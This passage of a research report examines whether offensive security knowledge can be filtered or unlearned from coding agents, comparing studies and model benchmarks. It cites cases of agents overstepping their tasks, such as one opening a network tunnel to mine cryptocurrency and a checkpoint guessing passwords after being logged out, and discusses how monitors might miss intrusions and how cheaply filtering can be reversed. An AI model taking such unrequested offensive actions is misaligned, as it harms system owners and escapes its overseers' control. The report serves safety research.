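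Coding tasks may also resemble the forget set more than school mathematics does. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless text restores forgotten material more effectively when its sentences are structured like those in the material. RMU's cybersecurity forget set came from GitHub, as do many of the tasks developers use to train coding agents. The mathematics result suggests that RMU can be undone without this similarity, but a close resemblance could speed up the recovery or help undo more robust unlearning methods.

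A developer could avoid the problem by applying unlearning after RL, just before release. This would not prevent attacks during training, which is when ROME opened its tunnel and OpenAI's agent attacked the software-package service. The model could also relearn the knowledge if customers fine-tuned it later.

A direct test of whether RL restores unlearned knowledge would need at least three versions of the same model: the original, one that had unlearned offensive security knowledge, and one that never had it. Researchers would train all three with the same RL on ordinary coding tasks and test them on practical security exercises before and after. If the unlearned model improved much more than the one that never had the knowledge, RL would have restored hidden knowledge. If those two models improved equally, the gain would more likely come from better coding or greater persistence.

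## Filtering the knowledge out of pretraining data

Data filtering removes chosen material from the corpus before or during pretraining, so the model has less chance to learn it. Unlearning starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge, and most of that knowledge tends to survive. Filtering can't repair an existing model, so developers have to train a new one from scratch.

Most of the published experiments filtered out biology or medicine. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) covered computer security, but only academic papers on it.

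### How a filter works

The developer first has to decide what knowledge to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues chose the kind of biology that the WMDP benchmark tests, and used 24,453 documents from its forget set as examples.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to define in computer security. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed 128 questions from WMDP's cybersecurity test and judged 20 harmless, including one about how to compress files. It calculated that a model scoring 58% on the test should still score about 30% after losing only the dangerous knowledge. A drop to 25%, the score expected from guessing, would suggest that the model had also lost some knowledge of ordinary system administration.

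The next step is a keyword search, which takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from the example documents, then flagged any document in the corpus that contained at least two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks.

A classifier can then read the flagged documents and estimate how likely each one is to belong to the target. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 labelled documents. In the data for the final part of pretraining, the keywords alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, and the classifier reduced this to 5.0%. It used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

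Suryanto and colleagues built their security classifier on a smaller version of the same base model, though they wanted to collect security text rather than remove it. So the tools for a security filter largely exist.

Finally, the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold and trains the model on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text when training their filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens, 550 billion.

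A classifier that does well in tests can still make a poor filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic on filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate classifier was a large model that followed written instructions. But when the researchers used it as a second check on documents flagged by a smaller classifier, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the smaller classifier alone worked better. One possible reason is that the researchers had tested the classifiers on documents written by AI, which may differ from real pretraining text.

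### How small error rates add up

Suppose 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is about the target subject, and a filter catches 95% of that text but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The table shows the result in billions of tokens.

| | Targeted text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 150 | 14,850 |
| Removed | 142.5 | 297 |
| Remaining | 7.5 | 14,553 |

The filter removes 439.5 billion tokens, or 2.93% of the corpus, but only about a third of them are targeted text. The corpus contains 99 times as much other text as targeted text, so even a low false-positive rate makes most of the removals wrong. If targeted text made up only 0.52% of the corpus, the estimated share of security text in FineWeb, it would be about a fifth of what the filter removes.

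The remaining 7.5 billion targeted tokens are also a lot. Suryanto and colleagues trained a specialized security model on 11.7 billion tokens of mixed security and general text.

The developer can lower the filter's threshold to catch more of the targeted text. If the filter then caught 99% of that text but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only 1.5 billion targeted tokens would remain. However, it would remove nearly 6% of the corpus, and five sixths of the removed text would be text the developer meant to keep.

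Real classifiers have the same trade-off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the content it targets, but only 44% of what it flags is content it targets.

### Results for biology and weapons

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They first made WMDP's biology test more reliable, because a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate version of the test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives.

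On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but slightly better than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. The researchers found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, but did not test whether the models could write code.

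Filtering showed its clearest advantage over unlearning when the models were trained further. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter reduced accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's margin over random guessing. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

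### Removing tokens instead of documents

Removing a whole document is wasteful when only part of it concerns the knowledge being filtered out. For example, a long guide to running a web server might include one paragraph on how intruders break in. A document filter must either keep that paragraph or remove the whole guide, while a token filter can remove only the paragraph.

Short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that the early OpenAI model GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. They tested token filtering on medicine, with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, in two forms:

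- **Masking.** The model reads the medical tokens, but training ignores its attempts to predict them. It can still learn something from them as context for other words.
- **Removal.** A placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original.

Both forms need a classifier that labels each token in context, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

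Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters by training 521-million-parameter models on data with 3% to 50% of tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage than document filtering to the models' ability in biology, a related subject the researchers wanted to keep.

In the largest models tested, removing medical tokens was far more effective than removing whole documents. With about 1/7,000 of the usual pretraining compute, an unfiltered model predicted medical text as well as the token-filtered model did. Matching the document-filtered model took about 1/30 of that usual compute. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably change.

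Token filtering also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After this training, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford found that adding even a few labelling errors to a good classifier made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove far more text, but this weakened the model in other subjects too.

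A more basic problem is that their classifier detects text about medicine, which is not always the text that teaches a model medical skills. A security classifier could have the same problem, since a bug report that never mentions an attack can still teach a model where programs tend to fail.

### Confining or suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Some researchers let the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part of the network they can remove. Shilov and colleagues did this with a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where the target was biology. They reserved a small group of parameters and trained the model as follows:

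1. Text labelled as biology updated only the reserved parameters.
2. For some of the other text, they switched the reserved parameters off, so the model learned to work without them.
3. The remaining text, which could include biology the labels had missed, updated the whole model.
4. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

This method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. Once the reserved parameters have specialized in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates them too. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on one million Spanish tokens.

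The biology model needed about 5% more compute to match an ordinary model's general performance. It lost more biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

Roland and colleagues used separate removable modules for several subjects, so that one training run could produce versions of a model with different knowledge. When they left half of the training data unlabelled, the model trained with filtering predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the model with removable modules.

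A third approach adds active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of their corpus, then used some of the removed text to push the model away from medicine. In simplified form, the two kinds of update are:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η ∇L(kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c η ∇L(medical text)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is its prediction error, η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of suppression. After every 50 ordinary steps, which reduce the error on the kept text, the researchers took one suppression step to increase the error on the medical text.

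In a model of about one billion parameters, this raised the amount of medical text needed to undo the intervention from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. General prediction barely got worse, but the model became somewhat worse at biology than with filtering alone. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining, so suppression made relearning slower but not difficult.

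### How much retraining undoes a filter

The studies disagree widely about how much protection filtering provides. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict protein sequences instead of ordinary text, with proteins from viruses filtered out of their pretraining data. The table compares its results with those of other studies.

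| Study | Model and subject | Retraining to undo filtering | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, biology | Resisted up to 305 million tokens | More than ten times earlier safeguards |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, biology | 85 to 92 million tokens | 13 million for RMU; 92 million for confinement |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion, medicine | 1.5 times as much as RMU for documents | 13 times as much as RMU for removed tokens |
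| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion, medicine | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million with RMU added; 2.09 million with suppression |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing | No unlearning method tested |

Much of the disagreement is probably because the researchers measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether retrained models could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much text a model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model can improve at this prediction partly by learning how medical papers are written, which takes less text than learning the medicine. The token counts are therefore not directly comparable.

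Even the most successful filtering gives little protection against someone determined to undo it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that, given suitable training text, reversing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain, since creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. Suitable text is much easier to find in computer security, where billions of relevant tokens are already public.

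The more important question for surfacing is whether ordinary training restores the knowledge by accident. The Wikipedia result is encouraging, but Wikipedia contains little of the hazardous biology in question. A coding agent's training data is much closer to the text a security filter would try to remove.

### Results at larger scale

Filtering reduces unwanted knowledge more in larger models. Roland and colleagues found this in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford found it for medical knowledge. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves in any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which it can also learn from other text. In their account, a larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so it loses more when text on that subject is removed.

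The protein models followed the same pattern. As unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Undoing the filter also cost more for larger models, though always less than $80.

All of these models are much smaller than a frontier agent. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. In the worked example, the filter missed 7.5 billion tokens.

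### Evidence on computer security

Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four special subjects. One subject was cybersecurity, represented by academic papers. When a subject was filtered out of the training data, the models predicted text on it less well, but their general performance was still about 99% of normal by the researchers' measure of training progress.

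This is weak evidence about removing offensive knowledge. The general text included educational web pages and a large collection of code, and the researchers do not describe removing security material from either. A model trained without the academic papers could therefore still have been trained on many security manuals and scripts. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out a security task.

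*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger results on cybersecurity, though its method, REX, is not a form of filtering. REX starts with a finished model whose layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. It adds new experts, trains the model to use them for hazardous text, and then removes them. A light application of RMU suppresses some of the hazardous knowledge that remains.

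The table shows scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The further training used 250 million tokens of general instructions.

| Model | Original | After REX | REX after further training | RMU alone, before and after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 57.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 27.5% → 40.6% |
| Intern-S2 | 58.9% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 35.7% → 51.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 50.8% | 29.4% | 34.0% | 26.8% → 35.7% |

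REX lowered general knowledge scores by less than three points. Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, but mostly recovered with further training.

The comparison with RMU does not show that the released model would resist retraining. Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back before the further training and removed them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb much of any hazardous knowledge that returned. A developer can do this, but someone who downloads the released model does not have those experts.

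If a developer used the same procedure for RL, the agent would have its offensive knowledge throughout training, which is also the drawback of unlearning just before release. It is also unknown whether the separation would persist through RL, because Jin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning.

### What a filtered agent can still find or work out

Filtering removes knowledge from the training data, but an agent can read new material while it works. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they were given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, and combining it with filtering gave better protection. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the summaries.

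The questions were designed to be easy for anyone with the summary, but carrying out an intrusion from a manual is much harder. Even so, a coding agent needs manuals, source code and error messages to do its job, so a developer can't simply block access to them.

An agent can also work out a missing fact from others it knows. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this point with mutual information, the measure used earlier to define erasure. For a perfect filter:

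I( D ; θ ) = 0

Here D is the excluded data and θ is the trained model's weights. The weights contain no information from D, but the model may have learned the same things from safe text. The equation also does not guarantee that the model would be slow to learn what it still lacks.

Filtering had uneven effects in the protein experiments. After Maiwald and colleagues removed all proteins labelled as viral, their largest model became hardly any worse at predicting mutations in the virus family that includes influenza, but much worse for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Some viral properties also seem easier than others to predict from what the model learned about non-viral proteins.

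Offensive security knowledge is likely to be similarly uneven. The details of an obscure flaw may appear in only a few documents, so a filter could plausibly keep a model from learning them. Knowledge of how to probe a network is much harder to remove, because an agent could work it out from ordinary knowledge of how computers connect.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. They doubt that it works as well on tendencies, since other researchers found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. An agent trained on filtered data might therefore be just as willing to look for an unauthorized way around a broken tool, but less able to find one that works.

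A filter applied only to the pretraining corpus can't keep out knowledge the model learns later, for example from recordings of stronger models like those used to train ROME. A developer would also have to filter that material and check whether the RL tasks themselves reward offensive security behaviour.

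## Whether offensive knowledge can be separated from coding ability

A developer who filters or unlearns security knowledge usually wants an agent that can still program. Chen and colleagues removed text about weapons without significantly lowering coding scores, but security has much more in common with programming than weapons do. The argument that separation must fail has three premises:

1. Finding a flaw in order to attack a program takes the same skill as finding it in order to repair the program.
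2. An agent can't do its work without knowing how to administer a computer.
3. General improvements in coding also improve offensive ability.

If all three premises are true, a developer can remove offensive knowledge only by making the agent worse at its job. But the premises fit some kinds of security knowledge much better than others.

### Four layers of security knowledge

The table sorts offensive security knowledge into four layers, starting with the one closest to ordinary work.

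| Layer | What it includes | What coding work would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| General administration | Managing accounts and permissions, running services, checking whether machines respond, connecting to remote computers | A great deal: the agent could not install software, start a test server or find out why a download failed |
| Understanding of flaws | Why a program crashes on unexpected input, or how a missing check lets the wrong person read a file | A lot of debugging and code review, and most of the ability to write secure programs |
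| Exploit construction | Turning a known flaw into a working attack | Little, apart from some low-level work on things like browser engines |
| Intrusion practice | Choosing targets, moving between machines, keeping access | Almost nothing, except in security work |

The last column is a judgement, because nobody appears to have removed these layers from a coding agent one at a time and measured what it lost.

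The premise about administration is the least doubtful of the three, but it depends on the agent's job. An agent that only edited files and ran tests in an environment the developer had already set up would need little skill in administration. But it could not do much of what people now want from agents, including many of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench.

The layers also depend on each other. Building an exploit requires understanding the flaw, and an agent that understands flaws and programs well might work out how to build an exploit without having read about it. Removing the text on exploit construction therefore may not remove the ability.

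In the ROME case, the agent probed a network, opened a tunnel and ran mining software. These acts mainly required general knowledge of system administration, so a filter that caught every exploit could still have missed all the knowledge the agent needed.

Several other cases are similar. The agent in Irregular's backup experiment used an administrator password it had found, and the one in OpenAI's social media task used a program that was already running with administrator rights. The Hugging Face intrusion drew on all four layers, and OpenAI's spreadsheet agent attacked a service, which requires more than knowledge of system administration. But in most of the reported cases, the agents relied heavily on the knowledge that coding work needs most.

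Removing the upper layers could still be worthwhile because it would limit how far an unrequested attack gets. An agent that probes a network and finds a weak machine does much less damage if it can't break in.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Someone repairing a flaw has to find the faulty code, understand why it fails and usually reproduce the failure to check that the repair works. An attacker has to do the same things first, so up to this point both use nearly the same skill. The repairer then changes the code, while the attacker has to turn the failure into control of the program. Epoch AI, a research group, treats finding flaws and developing exploits as separate abilities, both of which an attacker needs.

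Test results support the distinction between offensive knowledge and coding ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with the company's more powerful Mythos 5 on an internal test called OSS-Fuzz, which uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. Models get no clues about where the flaws are, and their scores depend on how far they get, from causing a crash to seizing control of the program.

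Opus 5 found a usable crash on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, so they were about equally good at finding flaws. But Opus 5 reached the top score on 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Two equally skilled models would differ by at least that much about 5% of the time, so this result alone is not decisive.

A test on the Firefox browser shows a clearer difference in exploit construction. The model starts from crashes that an earlier model found and tries to build a working attack on a version of the browser that lacks some of its usual defences. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221. Anthropic also cites this test as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, because the two models made at least partial progress about equally often. The test is weaker evidence for that claim, because the models don't have to find the crashes themselves.

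Two models can be close in coding ability but far apart in exploit construction, as Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 beat every other model on the benchmark Frontier-Bench and came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on another, CursorBench. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

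Anthropic makes a similar distinction when deciding which requests to block. Opus 5's safeguards let anyone look for flaws in source code, because Anthropic considers this part of writing secure software. They block exploit development and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. The distinction is imperfect, since attackers can read open-source code too.

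Such a line is also hard for a classifier to apply. Safeguards on the earlier Opus 4.8 allowed flaw detection by default and blocked exploit development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that these safeguards cut the model's score from 78.8% to 1.0% on CyberGym, a test in which a model reproduces known flaws in real software from a general description. Reproducing a flaw is a normal part of fixing it, so the safeguards blocked work that both attackers and defenders do.

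### Mythos Preview and untrained skills

The main evidence that better coding brings better offence is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In its system card, Anthropic described the model as a step change in finding and exploiting flaws. It could find previously unknown flaws with little human guidance and in many cases turn them into working attacks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic later wrote that they were most concerned by the model's ability to build the parts of an attack and combine them.

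Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to exploit flaws. Its security researchers called the model's abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", as quoted by harshitrathod.pages.dev (2026). They added that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

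Mythos Preview improved on Claude Opus 4.6 much more in exploit construction than in coding. *Claude Mythos Preview* (Bennett, 2026) reports that the newer model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. On the Firefox test, its rate of working exploits was 72%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

If an exploit takes many steps, a general improvement can produce a jump like this without any new security knowledge. Gains in reliability at each step multiply, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task.

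Anthropic's statement is good evidence that a developer can produce a model with strong offensive skills without trying to, but weaker evidence that coding practice alone is enough to produce one. A model that was never trained on security tasks could still have been pretrained on a great deal of text about security, and ordinary bug fixes include fixes for security flaws. The improvements in coding and reasoning may mainly have made existing security knowledge usable. If so, removing that knowledge from the pretraining data could still reduce the model's offensive ability.

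### The attempt to hold back Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement. The company wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them while keeping others. It did not describe the method or claim that the effort succeeded. The Decoder went further and reported that Anthropic had deliberately throttled these capabilities.

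The table compares Opus 4.7 with its predecessor. The CyberGym scores and the rise on SWE-bench Pro, a harder repair benchmark, come from Anthropic's launch chart, as reported in the blog post *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end*. The other coding score for Opus 4.7 comes from gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7*. The Cybench and Firefox figures come from the blogger thezvi's summary of the model's system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

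| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro, harder software repair | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| Cybench, capture-the-flag tasks | 96% | 96% |
| Firefox, partial progress towards an exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The evidence for a reduction in offensive ability is weak, although coding clearly improved while two of the security scores stayed flat, as a successful reduction would predict. The drop on CyberGym was about 11 of 1,507 tasks and could easily be chance. Cybench was nearly too easy for both models, so it could not have shown a gain. The models differed by one working Firefox exploit in 250 attempts.

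The share of attempts that made at least partial progress on Firefox about doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the opposite of what Anthropic was aiming for. Anthropic later reported a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2% of attempts, which is still well above the score for Opus 4.6.

Security scores might also have stayed flat without any intervention. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports a score of 157 for Opus 4.7 and 156 for Opus 4.6 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index covers mathematics and games as well as coding, so the small difference doesn't contradict the coding gains. But if Opus 4.7 was only slightly more capable overall, there may have been little improvement in security for an intervention to suppress.

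Anthropic's intervention might also explain why Opus 4.7 tended to give up early on ExploitGym. The intervention may have made the model less persistent at security work without removing its knowledge, but this is speculation without a description of the method.

If there was a reduction, it did not carry over to the next model. Opus 4.8, released in May, raised the CyberGym score to 78.8% and the rate of working Firefox exploits to 8.8%. It performed about the same as Opus 4.7 on OSS-Fuzz.

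### Leaving security training out of Opus 5

Anthropic wrote that it had "intentionally avoided" training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5, released in July 2026, still improved substantially on such tasks, which the company attributed to the model becoming more capable in general.

The table shows results with safeguards off. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench divides building an exploit into 16 stages and uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many dependent steps.

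| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average stages completed, with prompts to keep trying | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

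Anthropic avoided security training for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits on ExploitBench and Opus 5 produced 99. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model whose cyber skill Anthropic also attributes to general ability, produced none. So leaving out security training does not keep offensive ability at any particular level.

Mythos Preview, like Opus 5, reportedly had no security training, but it built working Firefox exploits in about 71% of attempts when Anthropic reran the test in May, a higher rate than Opus 5's. Whatever made Mythos Preview better at this may also account for much of Mythos 5's remaining lead over Opus 5, so that lead may not be mainly the result of leaving security training out of Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is still substantially ahead of Opus 5 on almost every cyber test it used.

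The gap between Opus 5 and the Mythos models nearly disappeared in attacks on whole networks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended networks from inside. Opus 5 completed a test range called The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a similar range with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.

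Exploit construction may have mattered less in the ranges because of how they were designed. Their weaknesses include outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which an intruder can often use without building a new exploit. If much of intrusion is administration and general persistence, a developer can't keep an agent from learning it just by leaving intrusion out of its training.

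One incident during internal use also gives a little evidence about tendency. A version of Opus 5 from partway through training was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic considers such actions rare attempts to finish a task and not a significant risk.

This is a fairly good candidate for surfacing. Guessing passwords is an intruder's technique, there is no indication that the user asked for it, and Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model on security tasks. The example is weaker because the model had lost access, which blocked the intended route. The guessing also required hardly any security knowledge, so no plausible filter would have prevented it.

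### Why these comparisons are not experiments

A controlled experiment would train the same model twice and change only one thing, such as whether training included security tasks. Anthropic's releases differ in many ways at once. A newer model may have different pretraining data, more RL, a different size or better demonstrations, and any of these could raise or lower a security score. Anthropic has not published a version of Opus 4.7 without the attempted reduction, or a version of Opus 5 with security training added.

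Anthropic also does not define what it counts as a cyber task, so it is unclear exactly what was left out of training. Repairing a missing permission check, for example, could be ordinary software work or security training, depending on who classifies it. Anthropic reports that it filtered and classified the pretraining data for Opus 5, but does not report removing security text. Opus 5 therefore provides evidence about leaving out security practice, but not about leaving out security text as well.

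Measurements vary too. Between May and July, Anthropic increased the number of ExploitBench attempts at each flaw from three to five, and Opus 4.8's average rose from 5.45 to 5.56. On ExploitGym, Anthropic had each model judge whether its own attacks had used the intended flaw, so differences in judging could affect the comparison. These variations could explain a difference of a point or two, such as the drop on CyberGym, but could not plausibly explain a rise from 2 exploits to 99.

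A controlled experiment would be affordable with small models, but they can't build exploits. Models large enough to build them are so expensive to train that developers are unlikely to train one twice for this purpose. A cheaper experiment would give two copies of one pretrained model the same RL, but remove security-related tasks for one copy. This would test the effect of practice, but testing the effect of pretraining text would still require two pretraining runs.

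### What defenders would lose

Removing offensive knowledge from a model would make it less useful to defenders, even if its ordinary coding ability were unharmed. Defenders have to understand attacks to detect them, and they often need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix before others.

Supporters of this view can most easily point to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. With Mythos Preview's help, it shipped 271 additional fixes in one April release, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. The page is marketing for Anthropic's security products, and a count of fixes doesn't show how dangerous the flaws were. Still, a model that didn't understand such flaws could hardly have found them. It is less clear how much the work depended on constructing exploits.

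Investigating an attack can also require working with material that looks offensive. Hugging Face reported that commercial models refused to help with its forensic work. Forensic investigators have to read malicious code and reconstruct what the intruder did, and a model or classifier may not be able to tell a request for help with this from a request for help with an attack.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, had a milder version of the same problem. He told CSO that Fable 5's safeguards automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said such rerouting affected less than 5% of all sessions. The rate could still be much higher for security professionals, since they are a small share of the model's users.

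These examples concern refusals and blocks, which a developer can lift for a particular customer. Removing the knowledge itself would be harder to reverse. A model without the knowledge might accept the forensic work and do it badly, and no exemption would help. Attackers could use an open model that still had the knowledge. If open models are only months behind the best closed ones, removing the knowledge from closed models would deny it to attackers for a limited time, while defenders who rely on closed models would lack it until it was restored.

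This is a strong argument against removing the knowledge from every model, but a weaker one for leaving it in every agent. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't need a model that can build exploits, and security teams could use a separate model that can. However, the spreadsheet agent needs most of the system administration knowledge and some understanding of security flaws, so it would still have the knowledge that most reported cases required.

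### Restricting access instead

Developers have mostly tried to solve the defenders' problem by controlling who can use the knowledge. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, its members include Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others, and Anthropic funded $100 million worth of use. Anthropic monitored the members' use but did not block it, because it had vetted them.

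A source told Axios that OpenAI planned a similar release through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some of the blocks on its widely available models for approved researchers and companies.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example of the approach. Anthropic released one model under two names, with strong safeguards for the public and fewer for selected users. The public gets the coding ability, defenders get the security ability too, and Anthropic doesn't have to separate the two inside the model. Safeguards can be very effective against direct requests. With safeguards on, neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 made any progress in the Firefox test.

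But access controls limit which people may ask a model for offensive help, and nobody has asked when an agent uses offensive knowledge during an unrelated task. The controls also apply only once the developer offers the model to customers, which is too late to prevent incidents during training like those at Alibaba and OpenAI. An agent in training has all the knowledge that the developer later restricts.

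Anthropic's safeguards use a small classifier on the model's internal activations, and a second model reviews anything the classifier flags. A developer could use a similar system to monitor an agent's actions during RL and stop an episode or cancel its reward. This would not involve approving users.

A monitor that watches an agent for offensive actions would recognize some more easily than others. It could probably recognize an agent building an exploit during a spreadsheet task, since hardly any spreadsheet work calls for one. But an agent checking which machines on a network respond might be starting an intrusion or looking for the server that holds its data. To tell which, the monitor would need to know what the task permits. Strictly limiting the agent's network access would often be simpler and more reliable.

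Restricting access to a model may even concentrate the risk of its offensive knowledge surfacing inside the developer. A company that withholds its strongest model from the public still has to train and test it, and its staff may use it for ordinary work long before release. The version of Opus 5 that guessed passwords was in internal use at Anthropic, where limits on customer access did not affect what it did.
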